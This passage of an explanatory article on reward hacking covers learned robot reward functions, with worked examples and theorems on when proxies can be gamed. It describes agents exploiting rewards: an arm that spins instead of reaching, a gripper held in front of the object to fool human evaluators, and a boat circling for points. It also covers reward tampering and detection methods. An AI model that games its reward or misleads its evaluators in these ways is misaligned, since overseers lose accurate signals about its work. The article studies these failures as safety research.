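# Reward gaming by learned reward models and methods for detecting it

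## How robots learn rewards and how a policy can game them

Reward gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that earns a high reward but does poorly at what the person who set the task wants. It occurs in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward for each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In robotics, the reward function is often learned. Engineers fit it to recordings of a person doing the task, or to a person's judgements of which of two robot movements was better, and then train the robot to maximise it. The fitted function is only an estimate. It can be accurate on everything in the data and wrong elsewhere, and a robot that maximises it may well end up in situations the data doesn't cover.

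Engineers accept this because writing a reward by hand is also hard. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used the example of highway driving. A driver weighs following distance, speed, distance from the curb and pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they doubted that they could write down the weights. They reported that, in practice, people tweak a hand-written reward until the behaviour looks right.

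### States, policies and returns

Suppose a robot arm has to reach a cup. Its state s at any moment consists of its joint angles, its speed and the cup's position. The arm takes an action a, which is a command to its motors, and then enters a new state that depends partly on chance. A policy π is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a reward function R assigns a number to each state. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the reward function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

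The return is the total reward over an execution, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return, so a quick reach earns a higher return than a slow one. Because chance affects the return, researchers compare policies by their expected return, the average over many executions.

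Much of the theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = w·φ(s), of a few measurable features of the state, φ(s), which the designer picks. For the arm, the features might be progress towards the cup and arm speed, and the weights w set how much each one matters. This assumption is less restrictive than it appears, because a feature can be any function of the state.

Linear rewards have a convenient property, which Abbeel and Ng derive in three lines. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

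E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted total of each feature. Suppose that over three steps the arm's progress is 0, 0.5 and 1, and its speed is 1, 1 and 0. With γ = 0.9, the counts are 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.26 for progress and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for speed. Weights of 1 on progress and −0.2 on speed give a return of 1.26 − 0.38 = 0.88, the same as the sum of the three discounted rewards.

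Two policies with equal feature counts therefore have equal returns whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's method relies on this. If a robot's feature counts are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its return is also within ε of the demonstrator's for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. The robot does not need to know the true weights, and the algorithm may not recover them. The guarantee weakens when the person cares about something that no feature measures, such as whether the cup spills, and the possible loss grows with the size of the missing term.

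Researchers measure how bad a policy is by its regret, which is the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the policy being evaluated. Both returns are calculated under the true reward, the one that represents what the person wants. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this difference expected value difference. They note that multiplying every reward weight by ten makes every regret ten times larger without changing which policies are optimal, so they require the absolute values of the weights to sum to one.

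### Fitting a reward to demonstrations or comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and works back to a reward. It needs some model of how a demonstrator with a given reward would act. The usual one rests on the Q-value, Q(s,a), which is the return the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The model says that better actions are more probable, but not certain:

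P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b. A person who acts this way is called a Boltzmann demonstrator because physicists use the same formula for the energies of particles. Ramachandran and Amir used this model in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) to compute a posterior over rewards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a candidate reward is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the person's actions under that reward.

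The parameter β represents confidence in the demonstrator. At β = 0, every action is equally likely and a demonstration provides no information. With two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. The higher β is, the more the robot interprets odd movements of the person's hand as deliberate rather than as noise. The data cannot determine β and the scale of the reward separately, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

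Preference learning asks less of the person. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They assumed that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B depends on the difference between the clips' total rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry model, here with β written in:

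P(A preferred to B) = exp(βG(A)) / (exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B)))

If two clips have equal returns, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. At β = 1, the clip with the higher return has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and a 98% chance if it is 4. Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to make people's actual answers as probable as possible under the formula. They assumed that 10% of answers were random, since people sometimes slip even when one clip is plainly better. Meanwhile, they trained a policy using the network's output as its reward, and took the next clips for comparison from the policy's newest behaviour.

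In eight simulated tasks, robots trained with this method on 700 comparisons per task performed nearly as well as robots trained directly on the true reward. The simulator had no reward function for backflips, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do them from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

### Many rewards fit the same data

A learned reward can fit a person's preferences without being the true reward. Suppose a person compares two clips of the kitchen arm and prefers clip A, in which the arm moves and reaches the cup, to clip B, in which it stays still. The features are progress to the target and arm speed, each summed over the clip without discounting. Two candidate rewards, one with all its weight on progress and the other with all its weight on speed, score the clips as follows.

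| Behaviour | (progress, speed) | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reaches the cup | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B, stays still | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C, spins on the spot | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 |

At β = 1, both rewards give A a 73% chance of being preferred to B, so the comparison cannot distinguish them. They differ on C, which the person has not been shown. The progress reward gives C a score of 0, and the speed reward gives it 5. A policy trained on the speed reward spins the robot's arm, which raises its learned return from 1 to 5 without moving the cup. If the person wants progress, and a full reach is worth 1, the spinning policy has a regret of 1, the largest possible for a policy that makes no backward progress.

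Any weights of the form (a, 1 − a) fit the comparison as well as these two do, and C outscores A whenever a is below 0.8. If every value of a between 0 and 1 is equally likely, there is a four in five chance that the fitted reward ranks spinning above reaching. Adding a thousand clips in which the arm moves fast exactly when it makes progress would not change this, but adding one clip of fast movement without progress would. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar case, in which a simulated arm folded up and spun after being trained on a learned reward with 96.6% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

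Demonstrations leave the same kind of gap, because a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on the problem, calls this degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere is always in that set, because every policy is optimal under it. Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial case, in which a demonstrator keeps returning to a state where one action leads at random to one of three places. The behaviour looks the same whichever of the three the demonstrator values.

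*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward would remain with unlimited data of several kinds. Data from a Boltzmann demonstrator cannot reveal two kinds of change to the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states this result as an equivalence: two rewards produce the same Boltzmann policy if and only if they differ only by these changes. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Rewarding the arm for each centimetre it moves towards the cup and penalising it for each centimetre it moves away is roughly of this kind. Over a whole execution the additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting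 state, which no policy can influence. The other change shifts reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping their average fixed.

Both changes are harmless if the goal is only a good policy in the same environment, since the optimal policies stay the same. Skalse and colleagues find that this holds for most of the data sources they study. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they show only which execution is better, not by how much. A robot needs to know the size of the difference to weigh a likely small success against an unlikely large one.

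So the spinning arm comes from finite data that leave out the behaviour the optimiser goes on to find, not from the ambiguity that remains with infinite data. If the person had compared every possible clip many times, C would have been among them, and the comparisons would have ruled out the speed reward. Skalse and colleagues name two further limits on the reassuring result. The first is that people are rarely exact Boltzmann demonstrators. The second is that if the robot learns its reward in one environment, such as a simulator, and acts in another, such as a kitchen, a reward that fits the first perfectly can take almost any value wherever the physics differ. This theorem applies only to rewards that depend on the state the robot lands in, as well as on the state and action before it.

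### Gaming and tampering

The spinning policy is a case of reward gaming because its return is high under the learned reward and low under the true one. Both halves matter. A policy that scores badly under both has simply not trained well, and the remedy is a better training algorithm. With gaming, a better algorithm tends to make things worse. (Theorists have since defined an unhackable reward, one for which no increase in return can mean a decrease under the true reward.)

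The idea of reward gaming predates learned rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess. The robot might cover messes with something opaque or switch off its own camera. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports a real case from a boat-racing video game, where an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, on fire and crashing into other boats, for a score about 20% above that of human players. People had written the scoring rule by hand, so anyone could read it afterwards and see the loophole. A learned reward is usually a neural network, which has no such rule to read. The OpenAI post proposes demonstrations and human feedback as possible remedies, but warns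 that a reward extrapolated by a neural network might have "unnatural" regions of high reward.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's return according to the model rose throughout training, while its actual game score plummeted. Freezing the model was important because when people keep judging clips as the policy changes, they see its new tricks and can mark them down.

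Leike, Krueger and colleagues distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. In gaming, the process that computes the reward works as built, but the policy finds behaviour that the process scores too highly. In tampering, the agent interferes with the process itself: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations that feed it, the code that runs it or the memory that stores the result. For example, some versions of Super Mario allow a player to run arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves, so an agent could in theory use this to give itself a higher score. A more accurate reward model helps against gaming, whereas tampering calls for more secure software, hardware and feedback. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* and explicitly exclude gaming from their subject.

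The line between reward gaming and reward tampering is not always clear. In one of the small grid-shaped test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. If it steps into a certain cell, it puts a bucket over its head, and every plant then looks watered. The paper classifies this as reward gaming. Under the later definition by Everitt and colleagues, it is tampering, because the agent corrupts the information that reaches the reward function. The spinning arm is clearly reward gaming, because it doesn't alter the camera, the code or the labels.

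OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and human evaluators judged it from video. The robot learned to hold its gripper in the camera's line of sight, in front of the object but not touching it. On video this looked like a grasp, and the evaluators approved. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

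This failure came from wrong human answers, whereas with the spinning arm the person's answer was right but there was too little data. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) lists the case under errors in human feedback. A reward model that fitted those answers perfectly would still have scored hovering as grasping, and more clips from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. No test that compared the learned reward with the same evaluators' judgments of the same video would have detected the error.

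### Detecting gaming without the true reward

If the true reward were available, researchers could easily detect gaming by comparing the policy's return under it with the return under the learned reward. They can do this in simulations they build themselves. Leike and colleagues, for example, gave each of their gridworlds a performance function that the agent never observed, and used it to grade the agent afterwards. They point out that in real tasks this function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and neither the designer nor the robot can observe it directly.

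The learned return can't show whether a policy is gaming the reward, because it rises both when training goes well and when the reward is being gamed. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-assembly task in which a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text, supplied the reward. The predicted reward increased during training, but the policy never solved the task. Measured success is better evidence but can also mislead. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a drawer-opening policy whose success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points while it was also learning to act on the wrong object.

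A detector therefore has to work from indirect evidence. Demonstrations show which states a competent person passes through, so a detector can flag a spinning arm, which passes through different ones. The answer to one new preference query, A against C, would be reasonably reliable and would settle what the first comparison left open. The posterior over rewards measures uncertainty. In the kitchen example, the candidate rewards all score A at 1 but score C anywhere from 0 to 5, and that spread is a warning. A reference policy, meaning a trusted or initial policy, provides a baseline for measuring how far optimisation has changed the robot's behaviour. An independent measurement, such as the weight from a scale under the cup, does not depend on the learned reward.

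None of these is conclusive alone, because unfamiliar behaviour can be good. In its second game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that astonished experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place this move on the same spectrum as the tricks of agents that game their rewards, and say there is no objective way to tell the two apart. A detector that flags everything unlike the demonstrations will flag a better way to reach the cup as well as the spinning.

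Evidence on how well detectors work comes from theorems, simulations in which the experimenter knows the true reward, studies with people, recorded robot executions and trials on physical robots. Theorems cover every case that meets their assumptions, while simulations give exact regrets, but only for the cases their designers thought to include. Studies with people, recordings and physical robots involve real judges, cameras and motors, but the experimenters must use human labels or measured task success in place of the true reward.

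## Theorems on when a learned reward can be gamed

The definition of an unhackable reward comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare the true reward with a proxy, which is any reward that a robot optimises in its place, whether learned or written by hand. The two are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which

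J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is the expected return. Going from π to π′ raises the return the robot is optimising and lowers the one the person cares about. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Ties do no harm, so an unhackable proxy may rate two policies equally when the true reward separates them.

The definition leaves out the training algorithm. Agents trained with deep reinforcement learning often settle on a poor policy and then change their behaviour abruptly when the training improves, so Skalse and colleagues preferred not to assume anything about which policies an agent passes through during training.

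### The cleaning robot

In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Two natural ways to simplify the true reward, each sometimes safe, are to leave a room out and to ignore differences in how much the rooms matter.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | A change that games the proxy |
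|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | No | None |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Yes | From bedroom and kitchen to attic only: proxy 0 to 1, true 2 to 1 |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | No | None |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | Yes | From kitchen only to attic and bedroom: proxy 1 to 2, true 3 to 2.5 |

Omitting the kitchen from the proxy is safe because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy includes. Omitting the bedroom as well is unsafe because the two omitted rooms are together worth more than the attic. The last two rows differ only in the kitchen's true value, so someone who wrote the proxy (1, 1, 1) would need to know that value quite well to tell which row applied.

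In all four rows, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, the safe rows are no longer safe. In the first row, a robot that cleans each room with probability 0.5 has an expected proxy return of 1 and an expected true return of 1.5. If it instead cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 each and the kitchen with probability 0.1, the expected proxy return rises to 1.2 and the expected true return falls to 1.3. The robot can't make such small changes when it has to clean whole rooms, but it can change probabilities by any amount.

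### Why linear returns leave so little room

The same thing happens in every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The visit count F(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. It is a feature count with one feature for every state-action pair, so the return is again a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a)

Think of the reward function R as an arrow in the space of visit counts. If a small change of policy moves the visit counts by d, the return changes by R·d. Now take two rewards whose arrows point in different directions, with an angle θ between them, and let

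d = R_proxy/|R_proxy| − R_true/|R_true|

The proxy return then rises by |R_proxy|(1 − cos θ), and the true return falls by |R_true|(1 − cos θ), so any nonzero angle θ gives a change that games the proxy. In the cleaning example, the angle is 35 degrees.

Gaming is impossible in only two cases. If the angle θ between the two arrows is zero, the rewards rank all policies identically, and Skalse and colleagues call them equivalent. If one of the arrows has zero length, that reward gives every policy the same return, and they call it trivial. An equivalent proxy must capture everything in the true reward that affects the ranking, and a trivial proxy provides no training signal.

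A robot can't produce arbitrary visit counts, since it can only leave a state that it has entered. The arrows in the formula are therefore the parts of the rewards that lie along attainable changes in visit counts. The rest, which includes potential shaping, doesn't affect the ranking. The set of policies must also leave room for the step d, or for a smaller step in the same direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies is open, meaning that every policy in it can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set, then the corresponding visit counts can also change slightly in every attainable direction.

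The argument does not establish how large the loss is. At an angle of one degree the pair is still hackable, but a change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by at most 2% of what the worst change of the same size would.

Skalse and colleagues give a shorter proof for policies that can remember the past. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is trivial. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A policy with memory can toss a biased coin at the start to choose which of these two to follow. As the probability of choosing the best policy rises from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum. If another policy reaches 30% of the way up on the true reward and 50% on the proxy, the mixture that chooses the best policy 40% of the time has a higher true return and a lower proxy return. Switching from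 the mixture to that policy would then game the proxy. So every policy must reach the same percentage on both scales, which makes the rewards equivalent. The proof fails for policies without memory because they can't remember the coin toss. In a hallway, for example, choosing left or right afresh at every step is different from choosing once and sticking to it.

### What holds for which policies

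The results assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, that every state is reachable, and that rewards depend on the current state and action. For each set of policies, the table shows whether a proxy can be unhackable without being equivalent or trivial.

| Policies considered | Answer |
|---|---|
| All policies, including those with memory | No |
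| All memoryless policies, including random ones | No |
| Memoryless policies within ε of the best return, for any ε above 0 | No |
| Memoryless policies that favour one action in each state with probability at least δ, for any δ below 1 | No |
| Any finite set, such as all deterministic memoryless policies | Yes, unless their visit counts all lie on one line |
| Infinite sets with no open subset | Sometimes |

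The third row shows that gaming remains possible even if training finds only high-scoring policies, which would make disagreements about bad policies irrelevant. The same argument applies within the set of high-scoring policies, because some of them can be varied slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

Finite sets of policies differ because there are gaps between the policies. The proof treats the true reward as a vector and rotates it towards a reward that reverses the ranking of some two policies. Two policies must tie before they swap places, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward that ties two policies and reverses none. When the policies fill a region, there is no first tie, because even the smallest rotation reverses some pair. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists. The proxy may be almost identical to the true reward, and the proof doesn't show that it is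 any simpler to write down or learn. Skalse and colleagues worked through a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce 12 of the 24 conceivable rankings, and tying any three of the four policies makes the reward trivial.

The exception for policies on a line is a correction from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). A linear reward can only rank policies along a line in one of two orders, so two rewards that rank them differently must rank them in opposite orders. The same paper rederives the main impossibility result from a more general one, which also covers learned models of how the world responds to actions. A robot trained in an imperfect simulator therefore has the same problem even with the correct reward, and the guarantee for finite sets doesn't hold for simulators.

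*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a useful approximate guarantee that is compatible with the strict impossibility result. It relaxes the definition so that a disagreement counts only if both returns differ by more than ε. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the simulated transition probabilities are within δ of the real ones (in total variation distance), no such disagreement exists when 1/(1 − γ) is below √(ε/δ). At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, returns range from 0 to 10, and the result rules out disagreements larger than 0.1.

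A similar calculation bounds the regret caused by errors in the reward. If a learned reward is within η of the true one at every state and action, each policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most η/(1 − γ), and the policy that is best under the learned reward has a regret of at most 2η/(1 − γ). With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.2 on the same scale. However, engineers measure the average error over their data, not the error at every state and action.

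### Small average error, large regret

Suppose an engineer fits a reward to 10,000 labelled recordings of the kitchen arm, and the reward is correct for every behaviour except one, which occurs once.

| Behaviour | Share of recordings | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the cup | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Stays still | 39.99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sweeps the cup onto the floor | 0.01% | 0 | 1.1 |

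The average error is 0.0001 × 1.1 = 0.00011. The policy that maximises this reward sweeps the cup onto the floor every time, and its regret is 1, the largest possible. A reward that was 0.05 too low for every behaviour would have an average error about 450 times as large but would still train the arm to reach the cup. A test on 1,000 new recordings has about a 10% chance of including at least one sweep.

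Lukas Fluri (2025) calls this an error-regret mismatch in a summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, an ICML 2025 paper he wrote with five colleagues. The paper examines which data distributions rule out the mismatch. It defines reward error as the average gap between learned and true reward over a data distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Given a permitted error ε and a regret limit L, a data distribution is safe if every learned reward with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

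The first theorem is encouraging. If the data include every action in every state with some positive probability, then for any L there is an ε small enough to make them safe. A second result says how small is enough:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest probability in the data) × L

This bound is tight to within a factor of √2, and it is strict because of the smallest probability in it. In a task with a million state-action pairs, that probability is at most one in a million. Since (1 − γ) times the ratio of ranges can't exceed 1, a regret limit of 0.1 requires an average error below about 7 in 100 million, even if the data are spread evenly over all the pairs. A real robot has far more than a million possible camera images, so its error would have to be even smaller.

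If ε is fixed in advance, however, data are unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits have a total probability below ε in the data. Raising the true reward to its maximum on all of those pairs makes the policy optimal. This changes the reward by at most its full range, and only on data with a total probability below ε, so the average error stays below ε. With ε = 0.001, the arm's recordings are unsafe because sweeps make up only 0.0001 of them.

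Fluri and colleagues show that no data distribution is safe if there are 1/ε bad policies that have no state-action pairs in common. For ε = 0.01, that means 100 bad policies whose state-action pairs must share a total probability of 1, so the data can't cover them all well. They also derive an exact test for whether a data distribution is safe, consisting of a list of linear inequalities, but computing the inequalities requires the true reward, which the engineer doesn't have.

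### What a reference policy repairs

A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one that produced the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that if the reference policy is not already optimal under the penalised true reward, training with this penalty on a sufficiently accurate learned reward produces a policy with less regret than the reference. The required accuracy may be unattainable, however. For any fixed penalty weight and permitted error, some data distributions are unsafe, because the learned reward for a rare behaviour can be high enough to outweigh the penalty.

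In the kitchen arm example, whether the penalty prevents reward gaming depends on its weight and on the learned reward for sweeping the cup onto the floor. The reference policy behaves as in the recordings, with an average true reward of 0.80. The penalty is the usual one, the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Under this penalty, a behaviour's probability grows exponentially with its learned reward. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained arm sweeps the cup onto the floor in only 0.05% of executions, and its average true reward rises to almost 1. But if the learned reward for sweeping is 2 instead of 1.1, the arm sweeps in 79% of executions and its average true reward drops to 0.21, well below the reference policy's, even though the average reward error is still only 0.0002. Lowering the penalty weight to 0.01 has about the same effect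 with the original reward of 1.1.

A separate theorem covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's comparisons of their answers. Under Bradley-Terry preferences and a KL penalty, the data are unsafe if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough. Fluri expects language models to meet that condition because there are so many ways to phrase a harmful answer. A well-behaved reference policy doesn't remove the difficulty, because the less often it does something harmful, the fewer labels its data contain about that harm.

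### Which errors training finds

These are worst-case results, as the researchers who proved them acknowledge. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts as much as the reverse, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find the former. Their example is that a robot won't solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. In the work by Fluri and colleagues, one badly wrong reward function is enough to make data unsafe, however unlikely a neural network is to learn it. Several later papers examine what particular training methods do.

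*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient, the standard way to train a policy by many small steps in the direction that raises its return. In the simplest version of the setting, each behaviour has a score that determines its probability. The score grows at a rate equal to the behaviour's current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. At the start of training, the arm's average learned reward is 0.80. The score for reaching the cup grows at 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while the score for sweeping grows at 0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.00003, which is 4,000 times slower. The arm therefore learns to reach the cup long before it could learn to sweep.

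Shang and colleagues prove that if the reward is wrong only on behaviours that the initial policy rarely produces, then for a limited training time T the trained policy stays close to the one that the true reward would have produced. The maximum initial probability of these behaviours that the theorem allows shrinks very fast with T. If the features have length 1 and the reward error is 1, keeping the two policies within 0.01 of each other requires an initial probability below about 1 in a million at T = 1 and about 4 in 100 billion at T = 2. The theorem also assumes a single starting situation, a simple policy and exact gradients. It gives a reason why training may stop before it reaches the errors that Fluri and colleagues worry about, but it offers little assurance for longer training.

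Some errors in a learned reward help training. Shang and colleagues prove that policy gradient can stall for an arbitrarily long time around a mediocre behaviour that the initial policy produces often, and a learned reward that wrongly scores this behaviour low can speed up training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that an accurate reward trains the initial policy slowly if it gives nearly the same score to everything that policy does, and that a less accurate reward with more widely spread scores can do better.

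Changing what the robot optimises can also weaken the negative results. Pessimistic algorithms choose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its return rather than the highest estimated return. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, the data need to cover only one good policy well, not all policies, and the robot is guaranteed to do about as well as that one. With only one recorded sweep, the lower bound for sweeping would be very low, and the arm would reach for the cup. The guarantee depends on valid confidence bounds, which are hard to get from a neural network.

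Choosing the data differently also helps. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) bounds the regret of a language model trained with a KL penalty by the product of two main quantities, the variance of the reward error on the labelled data and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of how often an optimised model produces an output to how often the data contain it. For an arm that always sweeps, the ratio would be 10,000.

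Dandapanthula and colleagues apply this to a model with one good output and K bad ones that the learned reward overrates. Suppose K is 100, the initial model produces bad outputs 0.1% of the time in total, and labelling an output corrects the reward for that output alone. Their theorem then implies, with 95% confidence, that after 71,000 labels on the initial model's ordinary outputs, the trained model still produces bad outputs at least 10% of the time, and more often under stronger optimisation. About 1,540 labels are enough if engineers draw the outputs from a distribution that favours what an optimised model might produce. Choosing that distribution requires the true reward to be within a known distance of the learned one, which they admit nobody can usually verify.

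*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats a proxy score as the true goal plus an error. Earlier analyses assumed that the goal and the error were independent. Without that assumption, selecting for ever higher scores can drive the expected value of the true goal to zero, even when very large errors are extremely rare.

### Specification or training aid

Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorems that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, so they recommend treating these rewards as aids to policy learning and not as specifications to optimise. An engineer would use the reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it. They also suggest alternatives to maximising a reward, such as imitation and quantilizers, which choose at random among the best few per cent of policies. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite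 Evaluation* (2026) argues that gaming is unavoidable whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. It draws on a 1991 economics result by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure.

Leike and colleagues were more hopeful in their 2018 paper on reward modelling, arguing that gaming can in principle be solved by improving the reward model. They proved that a suitable reward exists by taking the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as the user wants, and giving a reward if and only if the agent's history is in that set. If such histories are possible, any optimal policy under this reward behaves well. They said that whether this works in practice is an open question and possibly the greatest weakness of their approach, since a real reward model has to learn the right reward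 from a feasible amount of feedback.

The two positions are closer than they look because the proofs place different conditions on the reward. Leike and colleagues require its optimal policies to be good, while Skalse and colleagues require that it never rank any two policies the wrong way round. A reward can meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose the kitchen arm gets 1 for reaching the cup and 0 for anything else, which makes reaching the cup optimal. Early in training it succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise stays still, for an average true reward of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Later it succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise sweeps the cup onto the floor. Its learned return has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, but its true reward has fallen from 0.55 to 0.2. Training to the optimum would fix this, but stopping here would leave the engineer with a worse robot than before.

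Improving the reward is a realistic remedy only if the feedback can keep up with changes in the policy. The theorems of Fluri and colleagues concern a fixed data distribution, whereas Leike and colleagues recommended that people keep giving feedback during training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that collects preferences between executions of the current policy and those of a reference policy, corrects the reward to fit those preferences, and retrains the policy. The paper proves that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference. The proof requires error-free, regret-based preferences over every pair of executions the two policies can produce, and it shows that the reward is unhackable only relative to those two policies. In a simulated insulin-dosing task,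 training on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse.

The theorems support the more modest part of Skalse and colleagues' advice, which is to validate the policy itself. A repaired reward's guarantee covers only policies that someone has compared, and further training produces new ones. The theorems give much less support to abandoning learned rewards, because they don't show that the alternatives would do better.

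### How often hackable rewards cause gaming

The theorems establish that an average reward error of realistic size, measured on a fixed data set, can't guarantee low regret by itself. Any guarantee needs a further assumption, such as a limit on the error everywhere, data that cover the behaviours a policy could adopt, a limit on training, or a true reward that correlates with the proxy, as in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). Experiments are needed to measure how often training on a hackable reward goes wrong.

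Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran such an experiment in small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true return first rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, nearly all of those proxies were hackable. Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping the optimisation before the true return can fall. The rule requires a known limit on the angle between the two rewards.

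The 19.3% figure leaves out cases in which the true return falls from the start, and it depends on the worlds and rewards that Karwowski and colleagues chose to sample, so it is not an estimate for robots. A reward fitted to a person's demonstrations or comparisons also differs from a random blend in that its errors lie where the data were thin. Training may or may not lead the policy there.

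## Short tests that certify a robot's reward, in theory and in simulation

A person who doubts a robot's learned reward can test it with questions before relying on the robot. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) studied how few questions such a test needs. The aim was something like a driving test that a person could give to any robot, however it had learned. If the robot maximises a linear reward and the tester knows the reward's features, a few well-chosen questions can certify the robot's behaviour in every state. Few robots trained with neural networks meet those conditions, and the later methods for such robots offer weaker checks.

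### What a test has to guarantee

Brown and colleagues call a policy π′ ε-value aligned if

V\*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

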